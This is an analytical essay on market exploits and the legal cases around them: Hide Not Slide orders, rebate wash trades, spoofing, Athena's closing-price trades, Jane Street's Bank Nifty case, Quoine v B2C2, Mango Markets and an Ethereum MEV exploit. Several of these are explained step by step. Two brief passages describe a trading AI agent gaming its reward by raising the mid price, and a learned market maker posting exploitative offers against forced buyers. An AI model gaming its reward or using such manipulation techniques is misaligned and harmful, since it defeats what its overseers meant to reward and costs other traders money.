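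Speculative triggering is profitable because the network is so predictable, as Deutsche Börse says in its own presentation. Stephane Tyc, who runs the network provider McKay Brothers, told Global Trading that some venues have added randomness so that traders can't exploit predictability. If a switch delayed each message by a random amount up to 100 nanoseconds, a lead of 3.2 nanoseconds would rarely decide a race. Tyc also warned that too much randomness makes a market chaotic and inefficient.

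### Orders that hid instead of sliding

The dispute at Eurex is over whether traders exploited a gap the exchange had left. Direct Edge, which ran two American stock exchanges, offered its customers such a gap as a product.

American regulations require exchanges to avoid displaying quotes that "lock" the market, which happens when the highest bid on one exchange equals the lowest offer on another. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price may still not trade, because many exchanges charge a fee to the trader whose order executes immediately and pay a rebate to the one whose order was waiting, so both would rather wait. To avoid displaying a locking bid, an exchange can "slide" it by displaying it at a slightly lower price.

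Suppose another exchange displays an offer to sell at $10.02. A pension fund sends Direct Edge an order to buy at up to $10.02 and tells it not to pass the order on to other exchanges. Direct Edge has nothing for sale at that price and isn't allowed to display a bid at $10.02, so it slides the order to $10.01. A second later, a trading firm sends an order with the same limit but marks it "Hide Not Slide". Direct Edge also displays this order at $10.01, but secretly ranks it at $10.02.

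Then somebody buys everything on offer at $10.02 on the other exchange. A bid of $10.02 no longer locks the market, so the trading firm's order appears at that price, at the head of the queue. The pension fund's order either stays at $10.01 or moves up to $10.02 behind the firm's order, depending on its type. The next person to sell at $10.02 sells to the trading firm, even though the pension fund's order arrived first.

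When the price rises and a new queue of buy orders forms, the first place in it is valuable because that order trades even if only a few shares come up for sale. Orders at the back trade mainly when someone sells enough to fill the whole queue, and the price is then likely to fall. The firm at the front also collects the rebate more often.

Hide Not Slide satisfied the ban on displaying locking quotes by keeping the locking price hidden, but it still let a trader hold a place at a price where nobody could openly queue. This was more of a problem because not everybody knew about it. In *Dark Pools* (2012), the journalist Scott Patterson describes how Haim Bodek, who ran a small trading firm, spent months trying to understand why his strategy had stopped making money before an exchange representative told him at a party that he was using the wrong kind of order.

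American exchanges must file their rules with the SEC and follow them. The rules of Direct Edge's two exchanges described a single procedure for sliding orders. In January 2015 the SEC found that the exchanges had offered three, and that the rules did not explain which took priority. The exchanges had given complete information only to some members, including high-frequency trading firms that had advised on how the orders should work. The exchanges, by then owned by the rival operator BATS, paid $14 million to settle the case.

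The exchanges' offence was running their markets by rules that differed from the published ones, so even a trader who had read the whole rulebook would not have known how the queue worked. The SEC did not penalize the firms that used the orders or hold that this type of order was illegal in itself.

### Collecting rebates by trading with oneself

Exchanges pay rebates on waiting orders because an order book full of offers attracts other traders. An exchange can see that an order waited and then traded, but it's harder to tell whether the order gave anyone a real opportunity to trade.

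In September 2021 the SEC sued Suyun Gu and Yong Lee, alleging that the two friends had collected rebates by buying put options from themselves. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. An exchange normally makes such a scheme unprofitable by charging more for taking an offer than the rebate it pays for posting one, so a trader who does both loses the difference. According to the SEC, Gu and Lee found a way to collect the rebate without paying the fee.

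They used two kinds of brokerage account. One broker passed the exchange's rebates on to its customers. The other charged no fee for taking an offer, so the broker, or another firm that handled the order for it, had to pay the exchange's fee.

In an example with invented prices, account A, at the first broker, posts an order to buy 100 put contracts at $5 each. Account B, at the second, sells 100 contracts to A. The exchange pays a rebate of 40 cents per contract and charges a fee of 50 cents.

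| | Payment for the options | Rebate or fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | −$500 | +$40 | −$460 |
| Account B | +$500 | $0 | +$500 |
| The trader, owning both | $0 | +$40 | +$40 |
| B's broker or its partner | $0 | −$50 | −$50 |
| The exchange | $0 | +$10 | +$10 |

The trader has made $40. A owns 100 contracts and B owes 100, so the trader neither gains nor loses if the price changes. To close the positions, A posts an offer to sell 100 contracts at $5 and B buys them, which earns the trader another $40. If B's broker had passed on the exchange's fee, the trader would have lost $10 on each trade.

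The main danger is that someone else sells to A first, leaving the trader with options that may become worthless. The SEC alleged that Gu and Lee therefore chose puts on "meme stocks", shares that small investors were buying enthusiastically in early 2021. The puts had fixed prices far below the current share price, and Gu and Lee allegedly expected few other people to want them while the shares were so popular.

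According to the SEC, Gu traded with himself about 11,400 times and made at least $668,671 in rebates, or about $59 per trade. Lee did so about 2,300 times and made at least $51,334. Such transactions are legally wash trades, because the owner doesn't really change. The SEC charged both men with fraud. Wash trades cost somebody the fees, and they also appear in the public record as ordinary volume, which made options that hardly anyone wanted look popular.

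The agent in the earlier example raised the mid price to increase its own reward. Gu and Lee did something similar for real money, producing the quantity that earned the payment without providing what it was meant to measure.

### What the rules measured and what they were for

| Rule | What the exchange measured | What the rule was for | How they came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurex's limit on traffic | Complete frames per second | A stable network, and in Mosaic's view an equal chance in the race | Fragments could reserve a place without being counted |
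| Ban on locking quotes | The price on display | Getting buyers and sellers who agree on a price to trade | An order could hold a place at a hidden price |
| Rebates for waiting orders | Orders that waited and then traded | Offers that other people can use | The same person could be on both sides |

Eurex could fix its measurement by counting something closer to the start of a transmission. An options exchange has a harder problem because it needs to know who owns the accounts, and brokers hold that information. Direct Edge knew exactly how it ranked orders, so faulty measurement was not the problem there.

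Exchanges also earn money from the conduct they are supposed to police. According to Celent, a line at Eurex rents for €72,000 a year, so a firm that uses three lines instead of one pays €144,000 more a year. Mosaic suggests that this is why Eurex tolerated the practice. Direct Edge wanted the business of the firms it had briefed. In the rebate example, the exchange keeps $10 from every trade, even when the buyer and the seller are the same person. This does not prove that any exchange deliberately ignored the conduct, but the losses fell mostly on slower traders and on brokers, who could not change the exchange's rules.

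## Misleading other algorithms and moving reference prices

The fragments at Eurex and the hidden orders at Direct Edge exploited how an exchange handles orders. Other exploits target rival programs' reactions to orders, or a price that determines what somebody else's contract pays.

### Order-book imbalance

Many trading programs guess where a price will go in the next few seconds by comparing how much other traders are waiting to buy with how much they are waiting to sell. The usual measure is order-book imbalance. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, define it as

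(V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a),

where V_b is the number of shares in buy orders at the bid and V_a is the number in sell orders at the ask. It lies between −1 and 1. They call a book buy-heavy if the imbalance is above one third and sell-heavy if it is below minus one third. In the first section's invented book, there are orders to buy 600 shares at €10.00 and to sell 400 at €10.02, so the imbalance is 200/1,000 = 0.2 and the book is neutral.

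The imbalance between buy and sell orders waiting in the book predicts trading well. Cartea and colleagues studied Apple's shares on Nasdaq in April 2023. Orders to buy immediately arrived about once every 2 seconds when the book was buy-heavy, every 6 seconds when neutral, and every 17 seconds when sell-heavy. A waiting sell order at the best price had a 19 percent chance of trading within a second in a buy-heavy book and a 13 percent chance in a neutral one. Amazon and Intel showed the same pattern.

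Prices tend to rise when the order book is buy-heavy, meaning it holds more buy orders than sell orders. One reason is that if few shares are for sale at €10.02, a few purchases use them up and the ask rises to €10.03. Another is that people who want a lot of shares often leave some of their orders where others can see them. A market maker that ignored the imbalance would keep selling shares just before they went up, so it has good reason to raise its prices when the book becomes buy-heavy.

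These figures don't prove that a fake order would have the same effect as a real one, since genuine buyers may cause both the long queue and the purchases that follow. But a program whose only input is the order book can't distinguish fake orders from real ones.

### How spoofing works

Take the same book, and suppose a trader owns 200 shares. Selling them at once would bring in €10.00 each. A spoofer can do better:

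1. The trader posts a genuine order to sell the 200 shares at €10.02, behind the 400 already there. The book now shows 600 shares on each side, so the imbalance is zero.
2. The trader posts an order to buy 3,000 shares at €10.00, intending to cancel it. The imbalance jumps to 3,000/4,200, or 0.71. The 600 shares of real buy orders ahead of it in the queue give some protection, because the large order trades only if someone sells more than that.
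3. Programs that use the imbalance now predict a rise. Some buy at €10.02 while they still can. Some market makers cancel their offers at €10.02 and post higher ones, which moves the trader's order up the queue. The 200 shares sell for €2,004.
4. The trader cancels the large order, and the price drifts back.
5. The trader repeats the trick in reverse, with a genuine order to buy 200 shares at €10.00 and a large false order to sell. When the genuine order trades, the trader pays €2,000 and cancels the false one.

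The trader has the 200 shares back and is €4 richer. An honest market maker can also earn €4 by selling at €10.02 and buying at €10.00, but it has to wait for customers, and the price may move against it while it waits. The spoofer gets customers to come sooner, and a program can do this many times a day.

The spoof can go wrong if somebody sells 1,000 shares at €10.00 during the second step, because 600 go to the real buyers and the spoofer has to buy the other 400.

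In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues simulated a market to see when spoofing is profitable. Twelve traders ignored the order book, and twelve used recent orders and trades to estimate which prices were likely to result in a trade. The spoofer placed a genuine sell order and, just below the best bid, a false buy order 200 times as large. The second group's formula counted the false order as a bid that had failed to trade, so these traders bid higher, and the spoofer sold at the higher price. Spoofing was much less profitable when a market maker kept plenty of orders close to the share's underlying value. This suggests that spoofers do best in thinly traded markets, at least against traders who follow a fixed formula.

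Cartea and colleagues note that the American Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it can trade. Prosecutors have used the law against traders including Michael Coscia and Navinder Sarao. The definition has to include intent because honest market makers cancel orders all the time. However, it leaves out false orders that expire by themselves, and it is hard to apply to a learning program that arrives at the same sequence of orders without anyone intending it.

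### Two day traders and Timber Hill

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, used only real trades to make money from a rival's algorithm in thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. Timber Hill, a market maker belonging to the American firm Interactive Brokers, used a program to quote prices for these shares. Larsen and Veiby learned that the program raised its quotes after a purchase and lowered them after a sale, and that a tiny trade moved the quotes as much as a big one.

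To see how that can be profitable, suppose the program offers to buy at 9.90 kroner and sell at 10.00, and raises both prices by 0.10 after each purchase.

| Trade | Price in kroner | Cash paid or received | Program's bid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 10.00 | −10,000 | 10.00 |
| Buy 10 shares | 10.10 | −101 | 10.10 |
| Buy 10 shares | 10.20 | −102 | 10.20 |
| Buy 10 shares | 10.30 | −103 | 10.30 |
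| Buy 10 shares | 10.40 | −104 | 10.40 |
| Sell 1,040 shares | 10.40 | +10,816 | |

The trader makes 406 kroner. Normally, a trader who pushes a price up by buying pushes it back down by selling and loses money overall, as the buyer of 600 shares did in the first section. Here, the four small purchases cost almost nothing and raise the price at which the program buys back all the shares.

In October 2010 the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in May 2012. Norwegian law forbids trades that give false or misleading signals about a share's supply, demand or price, or that keep its price at an abnormal or artificial level. In essence, the Supreme Court reasoned that the men had really bought and sold the shares at prices anyone could see, that the quotes moved because Timber Hill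 had programmed them to, and that Timber Hill was responsible for the weakness in its program.

The case against them had some merit. In the example, the only reason to buy ten shares at a time is to raise the price. A market maker usually takes a purchase as a sign that somebody thinks the shares are worth more, which is false in this case.

Still, exploiting a predictable program is different from deceiving it. The spoofer's 3,000-share order gives the false impression that someone wants to buy 3,000 shares, whereas the ten-share purchases were real trades. Timber Hill's program had accurate information and reacted to it badly. A human dealer would probably not have raised the price four times in response to purchases totaling 40 shares and then bought back 1,040 at the highest price.

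Snipers also profit from programs that react predictably, but they wait for news to make a quote wrong. Larsen and Veiby's case was harder to decide because they caused the wrong quotes themselves.

### Athena's "Gravy"

Timber Hill could protect itself by rewriting its program, but investors have no such defence if they have agreed in advance to trade at a price someone else can move. Each afternoon, Nasdaq holds a closing auction for people who want to trade at the day's final price, whatever it turns out to be. The auction price can't be far from the last prices in ordinary trading.

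According to the SEC (2014), the New York firm Athena Capital Research manipulated the closing prices of thousands of stocks between June and December 2009. As Katten's *Bridging the Week* (2014) explains, Nasdaq announced ten minutes before the close how far buy and sell orders for the auction were out of balance. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena placed an order to sell in the auction and bought the shares it needed in ordinary trading. A program called Gravy made many of these purchases in the last two seconds of the trading day.

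Suppose auction buyers want 10,000 more shares than sellers are offering, and the share trades at $20.00. Athena places an order to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. In the last two seconds before the auction, it buys 10,000 shares at an average of $20.02, which pushes the price up to $20.04. If the auction price is also $20.04, Athena makes $200, and everyone who buys in the auction pays four cents a share more than the earlier price.

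This resembles the badly designed reward in the first section. That agent raised the mid price to make its shares look more valuable but couldn't find anyone to buy them at the new price, whereas a closing auction already has buyers.

For the scheme to work, Athena had to be confident that its auction order would trade. The SEC found that programs called Collars gave the firm's orders priority over other orders, so that more than 98 percent of them traded at least in part. Athena was a small firm, but its last-second trading made up more than 70 percent of the volume in the affected shares just before the close.

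Buying late can be legitimate, since a firm that has promised to sell 10,000 shares at the close has to acquire them. Athena's internal emails made an innocent explanation less plausible. Staff called the effect of the program's trading on prices "owning the game", which shows they knew about it and suggests they welcomed it. Athena paid $1 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC described it as the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

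Athena's purchases were as real as Larsen and Veiby's, so making real trades is not always a defence. The two cases fell under different countries' laws, but they also differed in who lost money. The Norwegians mainly took money from the firm whose program set the price, while Athena's gains came from auction customers who had no influence over its trading.

### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

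The biggest current dispute over a reference price is in India. Jane Street, an American trading firm, made $4.3 billion in trading gains there in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, barred four of the firm's companies from trading and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, as unlawful gains. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the full allegations. The order is interim, and SEBI issued it before the firm had replied.

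The case is about options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option pays its owner the amount by which the index finishes above a fixed level, called the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which the index finishes below it. A trader can therefore bet on a fall in the index by buying puts and selling calls.

On days when Bank Nifty options expired, far more people traded them than traded the shares. On 17 January 2024, more than 1.6 million accounts traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks. SEBI calculated that trading in the options, converted into equivalent amounts of shares, was 353 times as large as trading in the shares. A firm could therefore spend a moderate amount on bank shares and affect the price on which an enormous number of options depended.

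SEBI analysed that day in detail because it was Jane Street's most profitable in these options. Bank shares had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI's order alleges the following:

1. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures on them, which supported the index. In most of the banks, it accounted for 15 to 25 percent of trading.
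2. During the same hours, it bought puts and sold calls, adding 321 billion rupees to its bet on a fall. (This is the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the options from a small move in the index.) According to SEBI, the support for the index made the puts cheaper and the calls more expensive, so the firm got better prices from people who didn't know why the index was holding up.
3. From 11:49 until the close, it sold what it had bought and somewhat more, pushing the index down.
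4. It lost 616 million rupees trading the shares and futures, and made 7.35 billion on the options.

SEBI says it found the same pattern on 14 other days. On three more days, the firm allegedly did little until the last hour, then traded heavily in the shares and futures to move the index in favour of its options. SEBI calls this "extended marking the close". It resembles Athena's method, except that the profit came from options instead of an auction.

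In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange warned Jane Street to avoid very large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI says the firm still held very large options positions in May.

### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street denies manipulation. It told its staff in July 2025 that the trading was basic index arbitrage, which means buying an index where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. In this case, the firm would have bought the bank shares and sold the index through options.

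Prices in SEBI's own order support part of this defence. Buying a call and selling a put with a strike of 47,000 pays the final index minus 47,000, whether the index rises or falls. Adding 47,000 to the difference between the two option prices therefore gives the index level at which people were effectively trading in the options market. At the end of the first minute, the call cost 479.90 rupees and the put 144.90, so the options implied an index of 47,335. The shares implied only 46,814. The same calculation for later minutes gives:

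| End of minute | Index according to shares | Index according to options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

The first gap is approximate, because prices were changing fast and the last trades in each minute may have been some seconds apart. But it is large, and anyone who could trade in both markets had a strong reason to buy the shares and sell the index through options. The gap also makes SEBI's account of these minutes less convincing. If the rising index had tricked people into overpaying for calls, the price of this call should have risen, but it fell from 480 rupees to 308 while the index rose by more than 360 points.

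Arbitrage can explain only part of Jane Street's options position. An arbitrageur buys and sells in roughly equal amounts, so that it profits from the gap whichever way the index moves. During the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures in the six largest banks and added 87.5 billion to its bet on a fall, 15 times as much. By 9:22 the gap had nearly closed, but the firm kept buying shares and adding to the bet for more than two hours. Arbitrage can explain the share purchases and a matching amount of the options, but the rest of the options position was a bet that the index would fall.

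In a letter to SEBI in August 2024, the firm said its trades served to "manage overall delta". Delta is the sensitivity of an option's price to the index, so managing it means adjusting how much the firm stood to gain or lose when the index moved. Buying shares does offset a bet on a fall, but the firm was increasing that bet much faster than it was offsetting it.

Betting on a fall is legal, so much depends on why Jane Street sold shares in the afternoon. SEBI's argument that the sales made no economic sense by themselves, because the firm lost money on the shares, isn't strong. One half of an arbitrage often loses money, and a firm that has bought shares against expiring options usually wants to sell them by the time the options expire. The firm's incentive is more worrying, because its options position was several times as large as the shares it was selling, so it would gain more on the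 options from a fall in the index than it would lose on the shares.

It is unclear how much Jane Street's trading moved the index. SEBI's main measure adds up the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. During the morning purchases, ICICI Bank's shares fell by 6.45 rupees, from 994.20 to 987.75. By SEBI's measure, Jane Street pushed them up by 1,653 rupees and everyone else pushed them down by 1,659.

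These numbers don't measure price impact in the ordinary sense. If a stock has a bid of 100 rupees and an ask of 101, other people keep selling at 100, and Jane Street buys at 101 after each sale, the measure counts every purchase as a one-rupee rise. A thousand purchases would add up to 1,000 rupees, even though the quotes hadn't moved. The measure does show that the firm was willing to pay the ask instead of waiting for a better price. The firm's share of trading is better evidence that it affected prices, because someone who does a fifth of all the trading in a stock, mostly in one direction, very probably moves its price.

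SEBI's choice of days is another weakness. It started from the 30 days on which Jane Street made the most from Bank Nifty options and picked most of its 18 days from these. If the firm traded the same way on other days and lost money, those days would not be in the sample.

The three days of late trading look worse for the firm. On 10 July 2024 it sold bank shares and futures almost entirely in the last hour, while holding options that gained from a lower close. It had bought little earlier in the day, so the sales are hard to explain as the second half of that day's arbitrage. The firm may have been reducing some other risk, though.

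### Where the case stands

SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) said that most of the restrictions would end once Jane Street put the 48.4 billion rupees in an escrow account, where neither side could spend it. Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

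Since then the two sides have mostly argued about documents. Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to SEBI's decisions, to get more of the regulator's records. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports the firm's claim that late-2024 surveillance reports by the exchange and a SEBI department found no manipulation. The reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, including the day SEBI later analysed most closely. If Jane Street describes them correctly, SEBI will have to explain why its view changed. The firm's lawyer also told the tribunal that shares in the index had risen while Jane Street was selling.

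SEBI says Jane Street is stalling. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI had already handed over 10 gigabytes of data, and that the firm had not yet filed a reply to the interim order. The firm wanted records including drafts, minutes of policy meetings and transcripts of officials' calls. It also asked for complete order logs showing who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI had removed those names as irrelevant because it does not accuse the counterparties of collusion.

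On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The appeal does not challenge the interim order. That month, SEBI told the tribunal it was still investigating and had not issued a show-cause notice, a formal request for a firm to answer charges. More than a year after the order, nobody has ruled on whether the trading was manipulation.

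## Trading on faulty prices and software errors

Athena had to trade heavily to move a closing price, but a firm can also profit when a software failure leaves a price badly wrong. On the night of 19 April 2017, a program run by the market maker B2C2 sold ether, a cryptocurrency, on a Singapore exchange for about 10 bitcoin each, when the usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the sales until the next morning. The firm and the exchange then spent nearly three years in court over whether the trades were binding.

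### How Quoine's order book emptied

The exchange belonged to a company called Quoine, which was also its main market maker. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98 percent of the market-making there. Its Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to post Quoine's own orders. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces what went wrong:

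1. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped posting orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the problem was off.
2. Over the next six days, customers used up the orders that were left, until the book was almost empty.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether such borrowers could repay, by calculating what it would cost to buy back the ether from the sellers in its own book. With few cheap offers left, it concluded that they couldn't.
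4. The software then placed market orders for the two borrowers, which are orders to buy at the best price available, whatever it is. These orders went through the remaining cheap offers and reached B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

The third step can go wrong when too little ether is for sale at the usual price. Suppose a customer owes 100 ether and has 6 bitcoin. If ether sells for 0.04 bitcoin, buying back all 100 costs 4 bitcoin, so the loan is safe. But if the order book has only 50 ether at that price and the next 50 cost 0.20 each, buying back all 100 costs 12 bitcoin. The software then treats the customer as unable to pay, even though the price of ether hasn't changed on any other exchange.

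B2C2's price began as a safeguard for its trading program, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders in the book. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, realized that it would lack the orders it needed if the book was nearly empty, so he had it add an imaginary order at a "deep price". For sales of ether, he first set this price at a very high number, then at 50 bitcoin, and finally at 10. The imaginary order kept the program running, and it also meant that B2C2 would make a large profit if anyone traded when the book was nearly empty.

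B2C2 sold about 309 ether and received 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have got at the usual rate. Quoine's software didn't check whether the borrowers could afford the trades, and it spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

All the programs except Quoter did what their programmers had written. Each was reasonable enough in an ordinary market, but nobody had planned for how they would behave together in an empty one.

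### The reversal and the lawsuit

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Knight Capital had to absorb most of the losses from its own faulty software, but Quoine ran the exchange and could undo the trades. Pulsar strongly urged it to do so. Quoine cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". In a separate risk statement on its website, Quoine warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it didn't tell customers that this changed their contract. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, a judge of the Singapore International Commercial Court, held that the risk statement was not part of the contract and that Quoine had broken the contract's terms. He didn't order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its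 price had risen so much since 2017 that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages to be decided later.

In February 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld this decision by four votes to one. All five judges rejected B2C2's other claim, that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine mainly argued that the trades were a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake but didn't, and behaved unconscionably.

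This is hard to apply to programs, because nobody on either side knew that the contracts were being made. The court quotes two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who pointed out that if only knowledge at the moment of the trade counted, anyone who traded by computer would be immune. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a mistake that hadn't happened yet.

The majority answered that the programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether the programmer was trying to take advantage of that. Anything the programmer or the people running the program learn later, up to the moment of the trade, also counts. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that Quoine's book was emptying because of a fault,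 and had left his program running to profit from it, he could not have relied on having been innocent when he wrote the program.

Thorley had believed Boonen's evidence that he chose the deep price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at 10 bitcoin, had not considered forced purchases by borrowers, and learned of Quoter's failure only afterwards. Thorley called Boonen's programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They said Boonen could have known of the mistake only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events".

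The majority also doubted that there had been any mistake about the price. The borrowers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and that is what happened. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contract with B2C2.

Awkwardly, a programmer can do better under this test by not thinking about who would accept an extreme price. If Boonen had asked himself who would ever pay 250 times the usual price, the obvious answer would have been someone whose software had gone wrong, and B2C2's case would have been weaker. The rule about what a programmer should have known reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a court must also find unconscionable conduct, which is hard to show in someone who gave the matter little thought.

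### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He thought anyone who had seen them happen would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2's message the next morning supports him. He proposed asking what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they occurred. He also thought the law should be able to stop a party from insisting on the benefit of a mistake after discovering it.

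The majority called this kind of question wholly artificial. B2C2 and the borrowers had chosen to trade through programs and had not negotiated a right to review each trade before it became binding.

Mance's approach gives the more natural answer when a price is wrong by a factor of 250, but it would be harder to apply when a price is wrong by half, since market makers are supposed to charge more when few others are willing to trade. The majority's rule at least lets traders know which trades they have made, while reversals can hurt people who relied on those trades. Before Quoine took the bitcoin back, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of it on nine other exchanges.

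### Programs that learn

The Court of Appeal framed its test for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The court could therefore trace the trade back to the programmer. B2C2's program offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had written it to do so in those conditions, and he could be asked why.

The test depends on a person having chosen how the program would respond, not strictly on determinism in this technical sense. The court came close to saying this when it noted that B2C2's program could not "develop its own responses to varying conditions". Once training is over, a learned policy can be completely deterministic, so that the same order book always leads to the same order. But if training produced the price of 10 bitcoin, no programmer had a reason for choosing it. A program that picks at random between two prices isn't deterministic, but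 we can still ask the programmer why those two prices were in it.

Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a market maker in a simulator where the order book occasionally empties. Offers at absurd prices cost almost nothing while nobody accepts them, and they earn enormous profits when a forced buyer does. The agent could learn to post them. Its engineers rewarded it for profit and may never have checked what it does when the book is empty. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, the firm probably keeps the money. But the agent learned to make these offers because other traders' mistakes made them profitable, which is closer to the conduct that would fail the test than anything Boonen did.

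Parts of the test would still work. It would count against the firm if its staff saw where the profits came from and left the agent running to collect more, or if they deliberately refused to look, since the court treats wilful blindness as knowledge. But engineers who test a policy honestly can still miss what it does in a rare situation. If the agent keeps learning while it trades, the policy that makes the trade may not have existed when they last ran their tests.

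A later court could ask what a careful engineer would have tested for, or it could adopt Mance's question, which doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the price. The majority thought existing law could handle the case before them, but that legislation might be better if algorithmic trading called for a more fundamental redesign of the law.

### Mango Markets

Unlike Boonen, Avraham Eisenberg planned to profit from a faulty price. In October 2022 he took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform. The platform was run by smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold customers' assets and carry out transactions automatically.

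Mango let customers borrow against the value of their accounts, including profits on trades they hadn't closed. It valued its own token, MNGO, using prices from several other exchanges, where MNGO was thinly traded. Eisenberg opened two accounts and had one sell the other a huge number of futures on MNGO. Then he bought MNGO on those exchanges, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.

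In an example with invented numbers, account A buys 400 million contracts from account B at 4 cents. When the price feed reaches 44 cents, A has gained $160 million and B has lost $160 million. B doesn't have the money, but Mango's program counts A's gain as collateral. A borrows $110 million that other customers have deposited, withdraws it and never repays. When the price of MNGO falls again, A's collateral disappears and the depositors are left with the loss.

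Eisenberg later gave back $67 million in a settlement with the organization that governed Mango. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, he admitted what he had done but said it was legal. In 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication).

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. Prosecutors could therefore try those charges again (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango.

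The acquittal only partly supports Eisenberg's view of the law. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge let Mango's design define what its users could expect of each other on Mango, but judged the trading on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market. Prosecutors have appealed, according to DL News' *Court dispatch* (early 2026). The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

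### The brothers who baited the bots

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made about $25 million by exploiting a bug in software that helps set the order of transactions on Ethereum, the blockchain used by the cryptocurrency ether.

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Many transactions are public while they wait to be added, and their order within the block affects the price each one gets. Some traders exploit this with bots that carry out "sandwich attacks". When someone is about to buy a token, the bot buys it first and sells it immediately after that person's purchase pushes up the price. The person pays more as a result, and the trader running the bot keeps the difference.

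Computers called validators take turns adding a block. Most use MEV-Boost, software that lets specialists assemble the block for them. An intermediary hides the block's contents until the validator has signed it, so the validator can't rearrange the trades for its own benefit.

According to prosecutors, the brothers got around this as follows:

1. They set up more than a dozen validators and waited for one of them to get a turn.
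2. They sent out bait transactions to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded. Bots belonging to three traders responded with orders to buy about $25 million of these tokens first and sell them straight after the brothers' purchases.
3. The brothers' validator sent the intermediary an invalid signature. Because of the bug, the intermediary accepted it and revealed the block.
4. They changed the block so that the bots still bought, but the brothers sold to them instead of buying. The bots were left with tokens they could not resell, and the brothers had the $25 million.

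The bots made money from customers whose next trades were visible in advance. The brothers exploited the bots in the same way, much as Larsen and Veiby had exploited Timber Hill, but the brothers also had to gain access to the block's sealed contents.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related conspiracies. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the jury deadlocked after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation.

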